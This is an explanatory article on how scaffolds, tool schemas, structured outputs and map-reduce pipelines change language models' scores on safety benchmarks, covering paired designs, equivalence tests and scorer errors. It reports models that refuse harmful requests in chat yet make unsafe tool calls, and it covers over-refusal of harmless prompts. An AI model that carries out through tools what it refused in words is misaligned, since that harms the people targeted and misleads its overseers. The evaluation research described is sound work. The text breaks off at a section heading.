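# How scaffolds, tools and output formats change the safety of deployed language models

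## How deployed models are wrapped, and what a safety loss is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. The companies that build these models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and then test how well the training worked. The tester usually sends the model one prompt and grades the reply. In a product, other software sits between the customer and the model. It adds instructions, looks things up, offers the model tools, requires answers in a set format and acts on the model's replies. A model that refuses a harmful request in the test may not refuse it inside the product.

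Names for the software around a model vary. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts openly available models, separates the scaffolding (the instructions, tool descriptions and format the model works from) from the harness (the code that calls the model, handles its tool requests and decides when to stop). It also notes that some products use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the maker of the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms. Here *scaffold* means all the prompts and software around a model that determine what input it gets, how often it runs and what it can do. The *bare model*, the baseline for comparison, is the same model called directly, with one prompt and one reply.

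### Two requests on their way through a product

Suppose a company that manages rented flats gives its staff an assistant built on such a model. One employee types: "Tell the tenant in flat 4 that someone is coming on Friday to kill the wasps in her bathroom." Another types: "Email the tenant in flat 4 as if you were her bank and get her to send her card number." The first request is harmless even though it contains the word "kill", while the second is fraud.

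The model receives each request along with a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the company's developers have written to precede every conversation. It might tell the model that it works for a property manager and should be brief. Tests of "bare" models differ in whether they include a system prompt. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) ran the refusal tests in *OR-Bench* without one, while the direct baseline that Gringras (2026) used to compare scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding* includes a standard one.

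The *chat template* then turns the series of messages into one long run of tokens (words or pieces of words), with fixed markers to show where each system, user or assistant message begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two chat models that share a base model, Mistral-7B, but use different markers. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

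The assistant can also send email, so the input has to describe how. This description, called a *tool schema*, contains the tool's name, an explanation in plain language and a specification of the inputs it accepts. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface combines the tool definitions with the developer's system prompt into one special system prompt designed to instruct the model to use the tools. Both of our requests now come after a block of text about looking up tenants and sending them messages. Developers can also force a tool call. The interface then starts the assistant's reply for it, and the model writes no ordinary sentence before the call, even if asked for one, although that is where it would normally explain why it won't help.

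The software may then search the company's files and paste in the tenant's name, her email address, her last few messages and the bank she pays from. This *retrieved text* supplies an address for the wasp notice, but it also supplies most of the details needed to make the fraud convincing.

The company's mail program can't read free prose, so the developers require a *structured output*, a reply that must fit a fixed form. Often this is a JSON schema, a list of named fields and the kind of value each may hold. Here the fields might be recipient, subject and body. None of those is a natural home for "I won't write this." The documentation of OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, deals with the problem openly: OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that a refusal may not follow the developer's schema, so the interface returns it in a separate field, and the developer has to write code that checks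 for it. (Some systems enforce the form while the model is still writing, by blocking tokens that would break it.)

A bare model answers once and stops. A scaffold can run it many times, feeding each result into the next input, for example to look up the tenant, write the email and confirm that it was sent. In one of Gringras's scaffolds, a second call with different instructions criticises the draft. Another, called map-reduce, splits the task into sub-questions, has separate calls answer them and merges the answers. A call that receives only one fragment of the bank email may have little context to show what the fragment is for.

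The last component is the program that reads the reply. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." It writes a structured request, known as a *tool call*, which ordinary code executes before returning the result to the conversation. Tool calls change the consequences of a failure. If the model goes along with the fraud in a chat window, a person would still have to copy and send the nasty paragraph it wrote, whereas the property company's product emails it to the tenant.

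### Same weights, different behaviour

None of these layers touches the model's *weights*, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. It may seem odd that behaviour could shift all the same. But the weights don't hold a list of forbidden requests that the model consults. They define a function from input text to probabilities for the next token. Write θ for the weights, x for everything in the input and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is then a product of small steps:

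p(y | x, θ) = p(y₁ | x, θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁, θ) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂, θ) × …

This formula also covers refusals, whose probability depends on both x and θ. The bare model receives x, while the wrapped model receives a longer text w(x) that includes the system prompt, the tool schemas and the tenant's file. Sometimes the scaffold also fixes the first few tokens of the reply or rules out others. The probability of a refusal can therefore differ between the bare and wrapped models, even though θ is the same.

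According to Anthropic's guide to agent testing, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A refusal rate is a property of the combination, so it can change when the developer replaces the model or keeps the same model and rewrites a tool description.

### Refusal, harm and over-refusal

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests the model declines. It is informative only when the tester reports it separately for harmful and harmless requests. The training was meant to make the model decline the bank email, but if the model also declines the wasp notice, that is *over-refusal*, which Cui and colleagues define as refusing to give a helpful response even though a safe and plausible one is possible.

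Refusals of harmful and harmless requests need to be counted separately, because the same total can reflect different changes in safety. In an invented example, a bare model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and refuses 90 of the harmful ones and 30 of the harmless ones, 120 in all. In one scaffold it refuses 90 and 5, and in another it refuses 65 and 30, so total refusals fall to 95 in both. With the first scaffold, the product is more useful and just as safe, but with the second it helps with 25 more harmful requests and is no more useful. A high total can also be misleading. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that refuses every prompt would be perfectly harmless but completely useless.

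Röttger and colleagues read the replies by hand and sorted them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A partial refusal might say that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then list ways to pass the time.

The *harm rate* is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer or action. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack. The harm rate and the refusal rate don't always add up to 100 percent, because a model can agree to the fraud and then botch it by emailing the wrong person, or act first and decline afterwards. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked your flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. By the same standard, writing "I can't help with that" does little to protect the tenant if the model has already sent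 the email.

### The tests

"Safety" in the experiments to come nearly always means a score on one of a few test sets. They measure quite different things.

- **BBQ** covers social bias. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote short scenes about two people from different groups, each with a question and three possible answers. An old man and a young man run a book club: who was forgetful? If the scene doesn't settle it, the correct answer is "unknown" or some equivalent. In a longer version an added sentence does settle it, and the correct answer is one of the two people.
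- **TruthfulQA** covers common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, collected 817 questions that some people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The test exists in a free-answer version and a multiple-choice version. When the model answers freely, "No comment" counts as truthful.
- **XSTest** checks refusals in both directions, with 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. How to kill a Python process (a running computer program) is safe, and the matching unsafe prompt replaces the process with a person.
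- **OR-Bench** does something similar at scale. Cui and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones and a panel of three other models filter the results, which left 80,000 safe prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. About 1,000 of them form a hard subset, chosen because several leading models had refused them, and 600 toxic prompts serve as a check on models that answer everything.
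- **Model-written sycophancy items** come from a collection of test questions that Anthropic generated with a language model. A user states a strong opinion and then asks a question, and the safe choice is the answer that doesn't just flatter the user's view.
- **AgentHarm** moves from answers to actions. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, wrote 110 harmful tasks, which they expanded to 440 variants, each needing several tool calls. Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart: ordering a forged passport is paired with reporting a lost one to the consulate. The tools are imitations, so no real harm follows.

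AgentHarm scores harm and refusal separately. Its harm score gives partial credit for each step the agent carries out correctly, so it is an average degree of success, not strictly a rate. A separate judge checks every message in the run for refusals, because the agent sometimes refuses only after using several tools.

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy items mostly don't test refusal. An "unsafe" result on them is a biased, false or flattering answer, which is very different from helping with fraud. Because the measures differ in this way, Gringras, who pools four of them in one experiment, treats the separate results as primary and the pooled figure as a summary index. A refusal score also depends on the mix of prompts. Gringras's refusal test combines 125 safe and 125 unsafe XSTest prompts with 250 from OR-Bench's hard subset, so 375 of the 500 call for an answer. A model that complied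 with every prompt, including the unsafe ones, would score 75 percent.

### Why a score can fall after wrapping

If a tester runs one of these sets on the bare model, runs it again inside a scaffold, and gets a lower score, the scaffold may have made the model less safe. There are two other possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

**The model behaves worse.** The model declines when asked in a chat to impersonate a tenant's bank. When it gets the same request along with an email tool, it fills in the recipient, subject and body, and the message goes out. This is a real loss of safety, because the request is the same and the sent-mail folder shows the result.

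**The question has changed form.** Suppose a bias item in the style of BBQ describes a plumber and a violinist who shared a taxi, and the question is who left without paying. The options are the plumber, the violinist and "cannot be determined", and the bare model correctly picks the last. A scaffold then passes the story and the question to a second call but drops the options. Without any indication that "cannot be determined" is an acceptable answer, the model guesses the plumber. The score falls, though the same model would still have answered correctly if it had been given the options. The fall can still reflect a real problem, because customers will get worse answers if the product also strips useful context from their questions. But the fault lies in what the scaffold passes on, and a developer can fix it without retraining the model. The multiple-choice score isn't obviously the true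 one either, since few customers list options with their questions.

**The scorer misclassifies the reply.** Suppose the scorer looks for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as compliance. The wrapped model, which has to answer in JSON, correctly declines the bank email by setting a field called "send" to false and giving "impersonation" as the reason. The scorer finds none of these phrases and records a harmful answer. The model also properly writes the wasp notice, but the notice opens with "I'm sorry about the short notice", so the scorer records a refusal.

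Scoring replies by the phrases they contain is often sensible. Cui and colleagues scored their full set of 80,000 prompts this way because it is fast and cheap, and used a language-model judge only for the smaller sets. Other tests extract the chosen option from a multiple-choice reply. Any of these methods can fail when the form of the replies changes. While testing some off-the-shelf agent frameworks, Gringras found that a faulty text-matching rule had produced a spurious gap of 48 percentage points, and caught it only by reading the raw replies next to their scores. Anthropic's guide describes a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". The company's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has examined the details of the test and read some of the transcripts.

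## Measuring a change in safety

To judge whether a scaffold makes a model less safe, a tester has to know what the same model would have done without it. The usual method is a *paired design*, in which the tester gives the same items to the bare model and to the model inside the scaffold, then compares the results item by item. Gringras did this with six models from six companies, 2,617 items and four set-ups (the bare model and three scaffolds). That makes 62,808 replies, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions, mainly of empty replies and a batch from the wrong model.

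Pairing is fair, since neither side gets the easier questions. It also makes the result more precise. Write s for the share of safe replies with the scaffold and d for the share without it. The uncertainty of the difference is:

Var(s − d) = Var(s) + Var(d) − 2 Cov(s, d)

The wrapped model tends to fail the same items as the bare model, so the covariance is positive and the last term reduces the total. This reduction can determine whether a difference is distinguishable from zero. In ReAct, one of Gringras's scaffolds, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. Its safe-response rate is 0.8 percentage points below the bare model's. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated samples gives a 95 percent interval for that difference of −1.7 to +0.2, which includes zero. Gringras instead resampled the items at random 2,000 times, keeping each item's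 replies together, and recomputed the difference each time. The resulting interval runs from −1.2 to −0.2, which excludes zero.

Pairing also shows changes that cancel out in the totals. As a control, Gringras used 500 factual questions about AI that were unrelated to safety. Under map-reduce, 30.9 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong, but the overall score fell by only 0.8 points.

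If the wrapped model returns nothing for an item, the bare model's reply to that item has nothing to be compared with. On the refusal items from XSTest and OR-Bench, map-reduce scores 8.4 points above the bare model when all remaining replies are counted, but 6.7 points above it when the comparison includes only items that both models replied to.

Each scaffold also has its own internal prompts, such as the instructions to the critic, and Gringras can't separate their effect from that of the architecture. The results therefore apply to these versions of ReAct and map-reduce, and another implementation of map-reduce might do better or worse.

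### Points lost and extra failures

The simplest summary of a paired test is the *risk difference*, which is the safe-response rate with the scaffold minus the bare model's rate, in percentage points. In Gringras's study, the bare models responded safely 75.9 percent of the time and the same models under map-reduce did so 68.6 percent of the time, so the risk difference is −7.3 points.

Medical researchers often convert a risk difference (RD) into a *number needed to harm*, which is 1/|RD| with RD written as a proportion. Here it is 1/0.073, or about 14, so map-reduce produces on average one extra unsafe response for every 14 items that go through it instead of straight to the model.

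The number needed to harm for map-reduce depends heavily on the mix of tests. It is 5 on TruthfulQA, where map-reduce lowers the score by 19.3 points, and 12 on BBQ, where the drop is 8.3 points. Those two tests supply more than 60 percent of the items. The score hardly changes on the sycophancy items (+0.4) and rises by 8.4 points on the refusal items, so a tester who had used only the refusal items would have reported an improvement. If the four tests had equal weight, the average loss would be 4.7 points and the number needed to harm would be 21.

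None of these mixes resembles the messages a property company's staff type. An "unsafe response" here may also be a wrong answer about knuckle cracking, so the figure of 14 doesn't mean that one in 14 tenants gets a fraudulent email.

The number also becomes unstable when the risk difference is close to zero. For ReAct the number is 133, but the ends of the 95 percent interval for the risk difference, −1.2 and −0.2 points, correspond to 83 and 500.

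### When a small difference is small enough

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to show that a scaffold is harmless. It can miss a large loss when there are few test items, and it will detect a trivial one when there are tens of thousands. An *equivalence test* instead assumes that the true difference is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, then tries to reject that assumption, once for a loss and once for a gain. Running both tests at the 5 percent level is equivalent to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Gringras chose a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy.

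The 90 percent interval for ReAct runs from −1.19 to −0.30. It lies entirely below zero, so the loss is statistically significant (p = 0.017 after correction for three comparisons). It also lies entirely between −2 and +2, so ReAct is equivalent to the bare model by this standard. ReAct therefore probably reduces safety, but probably by less than 2 points.

Whether or not a difference is statistically significant, it can pass or fail an equivalence test, and Gringras's results include all four combinations. The results for single tests in this table use only items with a reply on both sides of the comparison.

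| Scaffold and test | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Excludes zero? | Inside ±2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, all four tests | −0.8 | −1.19 to −0.30 | yes | yes |
| ReAct, BBQ | −0.2 | −0.72 to +0.31 | no | yes |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | +0.2 | −1.54 to +2.07 | no | no |
| ReAct, refusal items | −5.2 | −6.39 to −4.13 | yes | no |

Map-reduce shows no significant difference on sycophancy, but the data can't quite rule out a gain of more than 2 points. People tend to misread this result as showing no difference. The last row is more worrying because ReAct passes the equivalence test on average but still loses 5.2 points on the refusal items. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and test pass.

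Choosing the margin means judging how serious the consequences of a failure would be. A margin of two percentage points allows up to one extra failure in 50. That may be fine for questions about which book club member was forgetful, but few companies would accept one extra fraudulent email for every 50 harmful requests.

### How many items, and how many runs

Before the experiment, Gringras calculated that 500 items per side would detect a drop of about 5.8 percentage points in four experiments out of five, assuming the bare model is safe 90 percent of the time. By the same formula, detecting a 2-point drop would take roughly 3,800 items per side, though pairing reduces this somewhat. Results for one model on one test therefore deserve more caution than the pooled results.

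Repeated runs of the same items can't replace new items. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as agents with simulated tools, ran every configuration three times, and counted each run as a separate observation, so 84 distinct configurations became 252 observations in their smaller comparisons. The three runs of a configuration share a model and a text, so their results tend to be similar. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that this makes the calculated error too small. When they kept only one run per configuration, 13 of their 16 significant differences between system prompts remained significant.

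Repeated runs show how consistent a model's answers are. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority verdict of five runs 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3 percent at temperature 1. A single run at temperature 0 therefore gives a fairly stable result, but the deployed product may well use a higher temperature.

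### Answers the program can't read

For BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy items, Gringras's program extracts the letter of the model's chosen option. The rule for finding that letter can affect the score. Llama 4 often discusses several options before giving its final answer. Taking the last marked answer instead of the first raised its BBQ score in one condition from 76.7 to 93.0 percent.

Some replies contain no readable choice. The tester can count them as unsafe (which clinical researchers would call an intention-to-treat analysis) or drop them (a per-protocol analysis). The decision makes a large difference for Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, because 5.7 percent of its answers were unreadable under map-reduce, against 0.3 percent when it ran without a scaffold. Its score on the multiple-choice tests falls from 84.5 to 69.8 percent (14.7 points) if unreadable answers count as unsafe, and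 from 84.7 to 74.0 percent (10.7 points) if they are dropped. Even if every unreadable answer counted as safe, the score would still fall by about 9 points, so most of the loss doesn't depend on how the tester treats these answers.

Other results depend more on the method. Google's Gemini 3 Pro loses 1.6 points under ReAct by the first method and gains 0.6 by the second. For DeepSeek V3.2 under map-reduce, dropping the unreadable answers increases the loss from 23.1 points to 25.0, because the model produced more of them without the scaffold than with it.

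The right way to score an unreadable reply depends on what the tester wants to know. When the property company's mail program receives one, it presumably sends nothing, so the tenant comes to no harm but doesn't hear about the wasps. Counting the reply as a failure makes sense when testing the product as a whole. Dropping it comes closer to measuring the model's own judgement, but may also remove the items the model found hardest. Unreadable replies can also have a mundane cause, such as a length limit. Through a provider that capped the length of replies, 3.0 percent of Gemini's answers were unreadable, against 0.6 percent through Google's own Vertex AI service. Gringras sensibly reports results from both scoring methods.

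### Keywords and judges

The refusal items have no letter to extract, so the scorer has to decide whether a reply is a refusal. An earlier version of Gringras's study used keyword rules. The current version follows the original plan and uses another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge. The two methods agree poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 replies, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

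Gringras then compared five exploratory findings under both methods. Only the drop in over-refusal under map-reduce held up, at 15.3 points by keywords and 13.7 by the judge. The keyword rules had created, reversed or overstated the other four. By keywords, DeepSeek appeared to soften by 14.2 points on borderline requests, but the judge's labels showed a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction. A 28.6-point drop in one measure of agreement disappeared under the judge. The rate at which a scaffold's separate calls leaked information was 39.3 percent by keywords and 4.4 percent by the judge. Gringras attributes these errors to agents reasoning at length before they answer, which keyword rules misclassify as partial compliance.

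A scorer that makes the same mistakes on both sides of a comparison mostly makes a real difference harder to detect. If its error rate depends on the form of the reply, it can also produce a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests both with and without a scaffold, but the scorer misses 5 percent of the refusals without the scaffold and 20 percent of the wordier refusals with it. The measured refusal rates are then 85.5 and 72 percent, and the tester reports a false drop of 13.5 points.

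Keyword rules sometimes work better than this. Cartagena and Teixeira found that theirs agreed with a model judge 97.1 percent of the time, and 135 of the 140 disagreements were refusals that the keywords had missed. They applied the rules only to the final message, after all tool calls had ended, which may have improved the agreement.

Judges also make mistakes. When GPT-5.2 rescored 200 of Gringras's replies, its agreement with the original scores (kappa) was above 0.9 on BBQ and TruthfulQA but only 0.49 on the refusal items. The same judge can even label identical replies differently. Larsen looked at 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B had produced exactly the same text five times, and the judge's labels varied on nine of them.

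### Trying every reasonable analysis

The main result may depend on the analyst's choices, such as which tests and models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. To show how much these choices matter, a *specification curve* repeats the analysis for every combination from a list of options and presents all the results in order of size.

Gringras listed 29 such choices in advance. The main curve varies three of them: the set of tests (three options), the set of models (three) and the treatment of unreadable answers (two), which gives 18 analyses. The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of a safe response are the safe share divided by the unsafe share, and a ratio below 1 means that the scaffold lowers them. For map-reduce, all 18 ratios are between 0.51 and 0.73, and all are statistically significant. For ReAct, only 12 of the 18 are significant. A wider curve varies nine choices and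 includes 256 analyses of map-reduce. Of these, 249 show a loss of safety, and the loss is statistically significant in 233.

The specification curve is good evidence that the map-reduce result doesn't depend on one convenient choice. The analyses reuse the same replies, though, so they don't count as 18 or 256 independent confirmations. The curve also doesn't protect against bad labels. The text-matching bug produced a spurious 48-point gap between agent frameworks, and the specification curve didn't reveal it either. Finally, a curve can't show whether a lower score comes from worse behaviour or from a change in the question's form.

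### Refused in chat, carried out with a tool

When a scaffold adds tools, a simple difference in refusal rates can miss the failure that matters most, in which a model refuses a request in conversation and then carries it out. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measure this with *conditioned divergence*. They wrote matched versions of each request, one as a plain chat message and one to go with tools, such as a tool that retrieves a patient's record. A tool call is unsafe if it breaks one of 20 fixed rules, for instance by asking for protected health data or leaving an approval field empty. If R is the set of requests the model refused in chat and U is the set that led to an unsafe call, then:

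conditioned divergence = |R ∩ U| / |R|

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of 384 matched harmful requests in chat (75.3 percent). With tools present, 150 of those 289 requests led to an unsafe call, so its conditioned divergence is 51.9 percent. The denominator includes only requests the model refused in chat, so a model can't get a high figure just by rarely refusing in chat.

The published rate of 54.4 percent means that Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on 209 of the 384 requests. Of these, 150 were among the 289 requests it had refused in chat, an unsafe rate of 52 percent. The other 59 were among the 95 requests it had not refused, a rate of 62 percent. A refusal in chat was therefore a weak sign of what the model would do with tools.

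The rules also fire on 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless runs, which is too little to matter here. More seriously, the prompts in each pair differ in wording as well as in tools, because the tool prompts name specific tools and the chat prompts never mention any. Gupta and colleagues say that they can't attribute the failures to the tools alone.

They also ran each request only once in chat, and refusals vary from run to run. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request six times out of ten. If it refuses in the chat run, the request enters the denominator, and the model may comply on the next run whether or not it has tools. In an ordinary risk difference, this variation roughly cancels because chance produces both refusals and compliance in the chat runs. Conditioned divergence includes only the requests refused in chat, so chance can push the result in only one direction.

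A second chat run would show the size of this effect by measuring how many of the 289 refused requests the model refuses again. Larsen's data give a rough idea. Across five runs of Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, the label changed at least once on 12.0 percent of prompts at temperature 0 and on 18.4 percent at temperature 1. Any two runs disagree less often. At temperature 1, the most common label covered 94.5 percent of runs on average, so two runs differ on at most about 11 percent of prompts.

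Chance therefore probably explains only a modest part of the 51.9 percent, though this estimate could be too low. Qwen3-8B refused 92.5 percent of the time on Larsen's prompts, so those prompts were probably more clear-cut than the ones Gupta and colleagues used, and Larsen found that labels flip more on prompts where a model sometimes complies. Any study that uses this measure should include the extra chat run, which would take little compute.

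Cartagena and Teixeira avoid the problem by counting single runs in which the model makes a forbidden call and its final message is a refusal. Variation between runs can't create such a case. But their count may include runs in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and only then refuses, which is a different failure from no longer refusing once tools are available.

### Small averages and large changes

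A scaffold can have a large effect on one model's safety even when the average effect across models is small. In Gringras's results, the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5 percent of the variance in whether a response is safe, while the choice of test explains 15.1 percent. But under map-reduce, on the same sycophancy items, Opus 4.6's score falls by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rises by 18.8.

Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. The average safe rates in the four set-ups are 75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6 percent, and their variance is about 0.0009. A yes-or-no outcome with an average near 74 percent has a variance of about 0.19, because single items differ so much. The variance between set-ups is a little under half a percent of that.

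Squaring makes moderate effects look tiny. Opus's fall on the sycophancy items, from 49.0 to 32.2 percent, would explain only about 3 percent of the variance even in a comparison limited to that model, that test and those two set-ups. Averaging across models hides more of the effect, because Opus and Llama 4 move in opposite directions, and the change across the five models with valid sycophancy data is just +0.4 points. In the full breakdown, such movements count as interactions, meaning that a scaffold's effect depends on the model or the test. The interaction between scaffold and test explains 1.5 percent of the variance, three times the 0.5 percent explained by the scaffold alone. A company that deploys one model in one scaffold needs the figure for that combination and can learn almost nothing about it from the 0.5 percent.

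Could a single safety score per model, averaged over tests and scaffolds, still be useful for comparing models? Gringras estimates this with a *generalizability coefficient*:

G = variance of lasting differences between models / (that variance + error variance)

The error here is the part of a model's average that would change with a different choice of tests and scaffolds. A G of 1 would mean that the models keep their relative positions whatever the choice, and a G of 0 that the differences between their averages come entirely from the choice. The estimate is 0.251, which would mean that about a quarter of the variation between the models' average scores reflects differences that would remain with other tests and scaffolds. But the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the averages could be anywhere from useless to very good for comparing models. The interval is this wide largely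 because the calculation uses only five models. Leaving out the sycophancy items raises the estimate to 0.58, with an interval almost as wide.

These data give no grounds for approving or blocking a model based on a composite score, though they don't prove that such a score is worthless. More testing would improve the composite only slowly. With eight scaffolds and twelve tests, the projected G is still 0.51. Gringras suggests instead publishing a table with a rate for every test in every set-up.

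## Splitting a question among several model calls

In Gringras's table, two of the three scaffolds leave the average score within a point of the bare model's. Nearly all of the average loss comes from map-reduce, which splits a question into pieces and sends them to separate model calls.

That is slightly awkward, because researchers had proposed splitting questions as a way to improve safety. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a paper from Anthropic, addresses the problem that a model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning behind its answer. When the model broke a question into sub-questions and answered those, its written reasoning more faithfully reflected how it reached its answer. Gringras's results don't contradict this, since reasoning can be easy to check and still lead to a wrong answer.

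Before collecting data, Gringras registered predictions that safety would fall steadily as scaffolds grew more complex and that TruthfulQA scores wouldn't change. Both predictions were wrong. In the post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras reports that three of five predictions failed and describes the disappearance of the answer options as something "found by accident". The post and the early versions of the paper count all 62,808 responses and give the reliability of a composite safety score as 0.000. The October 2026 revision gives it as 0.251.

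### The four set-ups

The six models, as they stood in February 2026, are OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. All ran at temperature 0 except GPT-5.2, whose temperature users can't set. Leaving out GPT-5.2 barely changes the map-reduce result.

The first set-up calls the bare model directly. The second is a ReAct loop with three local tools: a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search limited to the prompt. Gringras concedes that this loop is closer to asking a model to think aloud than to the agents companies deploy.

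In the third, one call drafts an answer and a second call to the same model critiques it. The critic's system prompt tells it to look for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content, and the draft can be revised once.

Map-reduce, the fourth, uses one call to split the question, several to work on the parts and one to merge the results. The splitting prompt is the same for every test, so it doesn't mention bias or misconceptions, and the model determines where to split each question.

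A scaffold's instructions can also conflict with the test's, because most interfaces offer only one system prompt and both sets of instructions have to go in it. In a feasibility check with a different delegating scaffold, a strict system prompt from the test stopped GPT-5.2 from using the scaffold in all ten cases. A tester who didn't read the transcripts would have reported that the scaffold had no effect on safety.

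### Where the points went

In Gringras's study, the pooled safe-response rates are almost level for the first three set-ups (75.9, 75.1 and 75.0 percent), then fall to 68.6 percent with map-reduce. The planned test for a steady decline is highly significant, but most of the drop comes with map-reduce, so more calls and more steps don't seem to be the problem in themselves.

The averages hide a lot of variation between models. The last three columns of this table give the change from the direct call in percentage points.

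| Model | Direct call (% safe) | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Gemini's high starting score isn't comparable with the others because the study has no valid sycophancy data for it, and sycophancy is the test on which the other five models do worst. Llama 4's overall score barely changes under map-reduce because a large gain on the sycophancy items offsets a loss of about 3 points on its other three tests combined.

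TruthfulQA scores vary more across set-ups than scores on the other tests, though they were expected to stay stable. Models pick the true answer 83.5 percent of the time when asked directly, 84.4 percent under ReAct and 87.6 percent with a critic, but 64.2 percent under map-reduce. DeepSeek's score varies most, with a gap of 47.5 percentage points between its best and worst set-ups on this test.

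On BBQ, the damage is easiest to see in the items whose right answer is "unknown". DeepSeek picks the stereotyped person on 2.7 percent of these items when questioned directly and on 28.9 percent under map-reduce. A company that used DeepSeek with this scaffold but had read only the bare model's score would underestimate the rate of stereotyped answers on these items more than tenfold.

The critic lowers the average score by 0.8 points, well within Gringras's 2-point margin, but it lowers the score on BBQ, the bias test, by 7.6 points. Gains of 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy offset most of that loss. On these figures, someone who added a critic to reduce bias would have got more wrong answers on BBQ, apparently in large part because of how the critic's instructions were worded.

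### How the answer options disappear

Map-reduce hurts most on TruthfulQA and BBQ, both multiple-choice tests. Gringras therefore logged what each call received and looked for the labels on the answer options, such as "(A)".

Option markers appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting call. They appeared in 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125 inputs to the workers (presumably the first, second and third worker for each item). The merging call still received the full question, including the options.

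Half of the items had no markers, so the fair comparison is with the other half. In that half, the options got through in only 8 of roughly 210 worker inputs, or about 4 percent.

An invented item in the style of BBQ shows how splitting a question could produce a biased answer. "A grandmother and her teenage grandson were in the kitchen when the smoke alarm went off. Who had left the pan on the hob?" The options are the grandmother, the grandson and "not enough information". The bare model reads the whole item at once and picks the third option.

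Under map-reduce, the splitting call receives the same text and produces two sub-questions. One repeats the story and asks who was in the kitchen. The other asks whether an elderly woman or a teenage boy is more likely to forget a pan on a hob. The first worker replies that both people were there. The second worker has neither the story nor a third option, so it replies that forgetfulness becomes more common with age. The merging call receives the original item and both replies. Only the second reply favours either person, and the merging call picks the grandmother.

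The merging call could still have picked "not enough information", since it has everything the bare model had. Missing options therefore can't fully explain the result. The model must also give its workers' replies more weight than the original text. The second worker lacked the option, but the splitting call had also turned a question about one kitchen into a question about old people in general. Counting markers detects the missing option but not the changed question. It would also miss options that the splitting call had rewritten as ordinary prose.

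Gringras ran into the same fault again in the study's own code. In a side test of three off-the-shelf agent frameworks, four models never chose "unknown" on BBQ, which looked like a dramatic increase in bias. BBQ stores its answer options in a separate field from the question, and the code that loaded the items for the frameworks had left that field out, so the prompts contained no answer options. Gringras found the mistake by reading the exact text that went to the models.

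The TruthfulQA loss is harder to explain, because a worker that gets a plain question about cracking your knuckles may well give the true answer unprompted, and the merging call then only has to match that answer to the list. Perhaps the splitting call tends to ask what people commonly believe, which would put the misconception into the workers' replies. We can't tell from the marker counts whether this happens.

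A control supports a similar conclusion. The 500 factual questions about AI are also multiple-choice and went through the same splitting, but no scaffold significantly lowered the score on them. If losing the options always lowered scores, this score should have dropped too. One likely reason it didn't is that the questions are like "does your model use self-attention?", where the possible answers are obvious without a list. With BBQ, it's much less obvious that "unknown" is allowed.

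The tracing shows that the options disappear and roughly where, but a log of inputs can't show how many of the lost points their absence explains. Finding that out requires putting the options back and measuring again, as Gringras did in a smaller follow-up experiment.

### Two models that move in opposite directions

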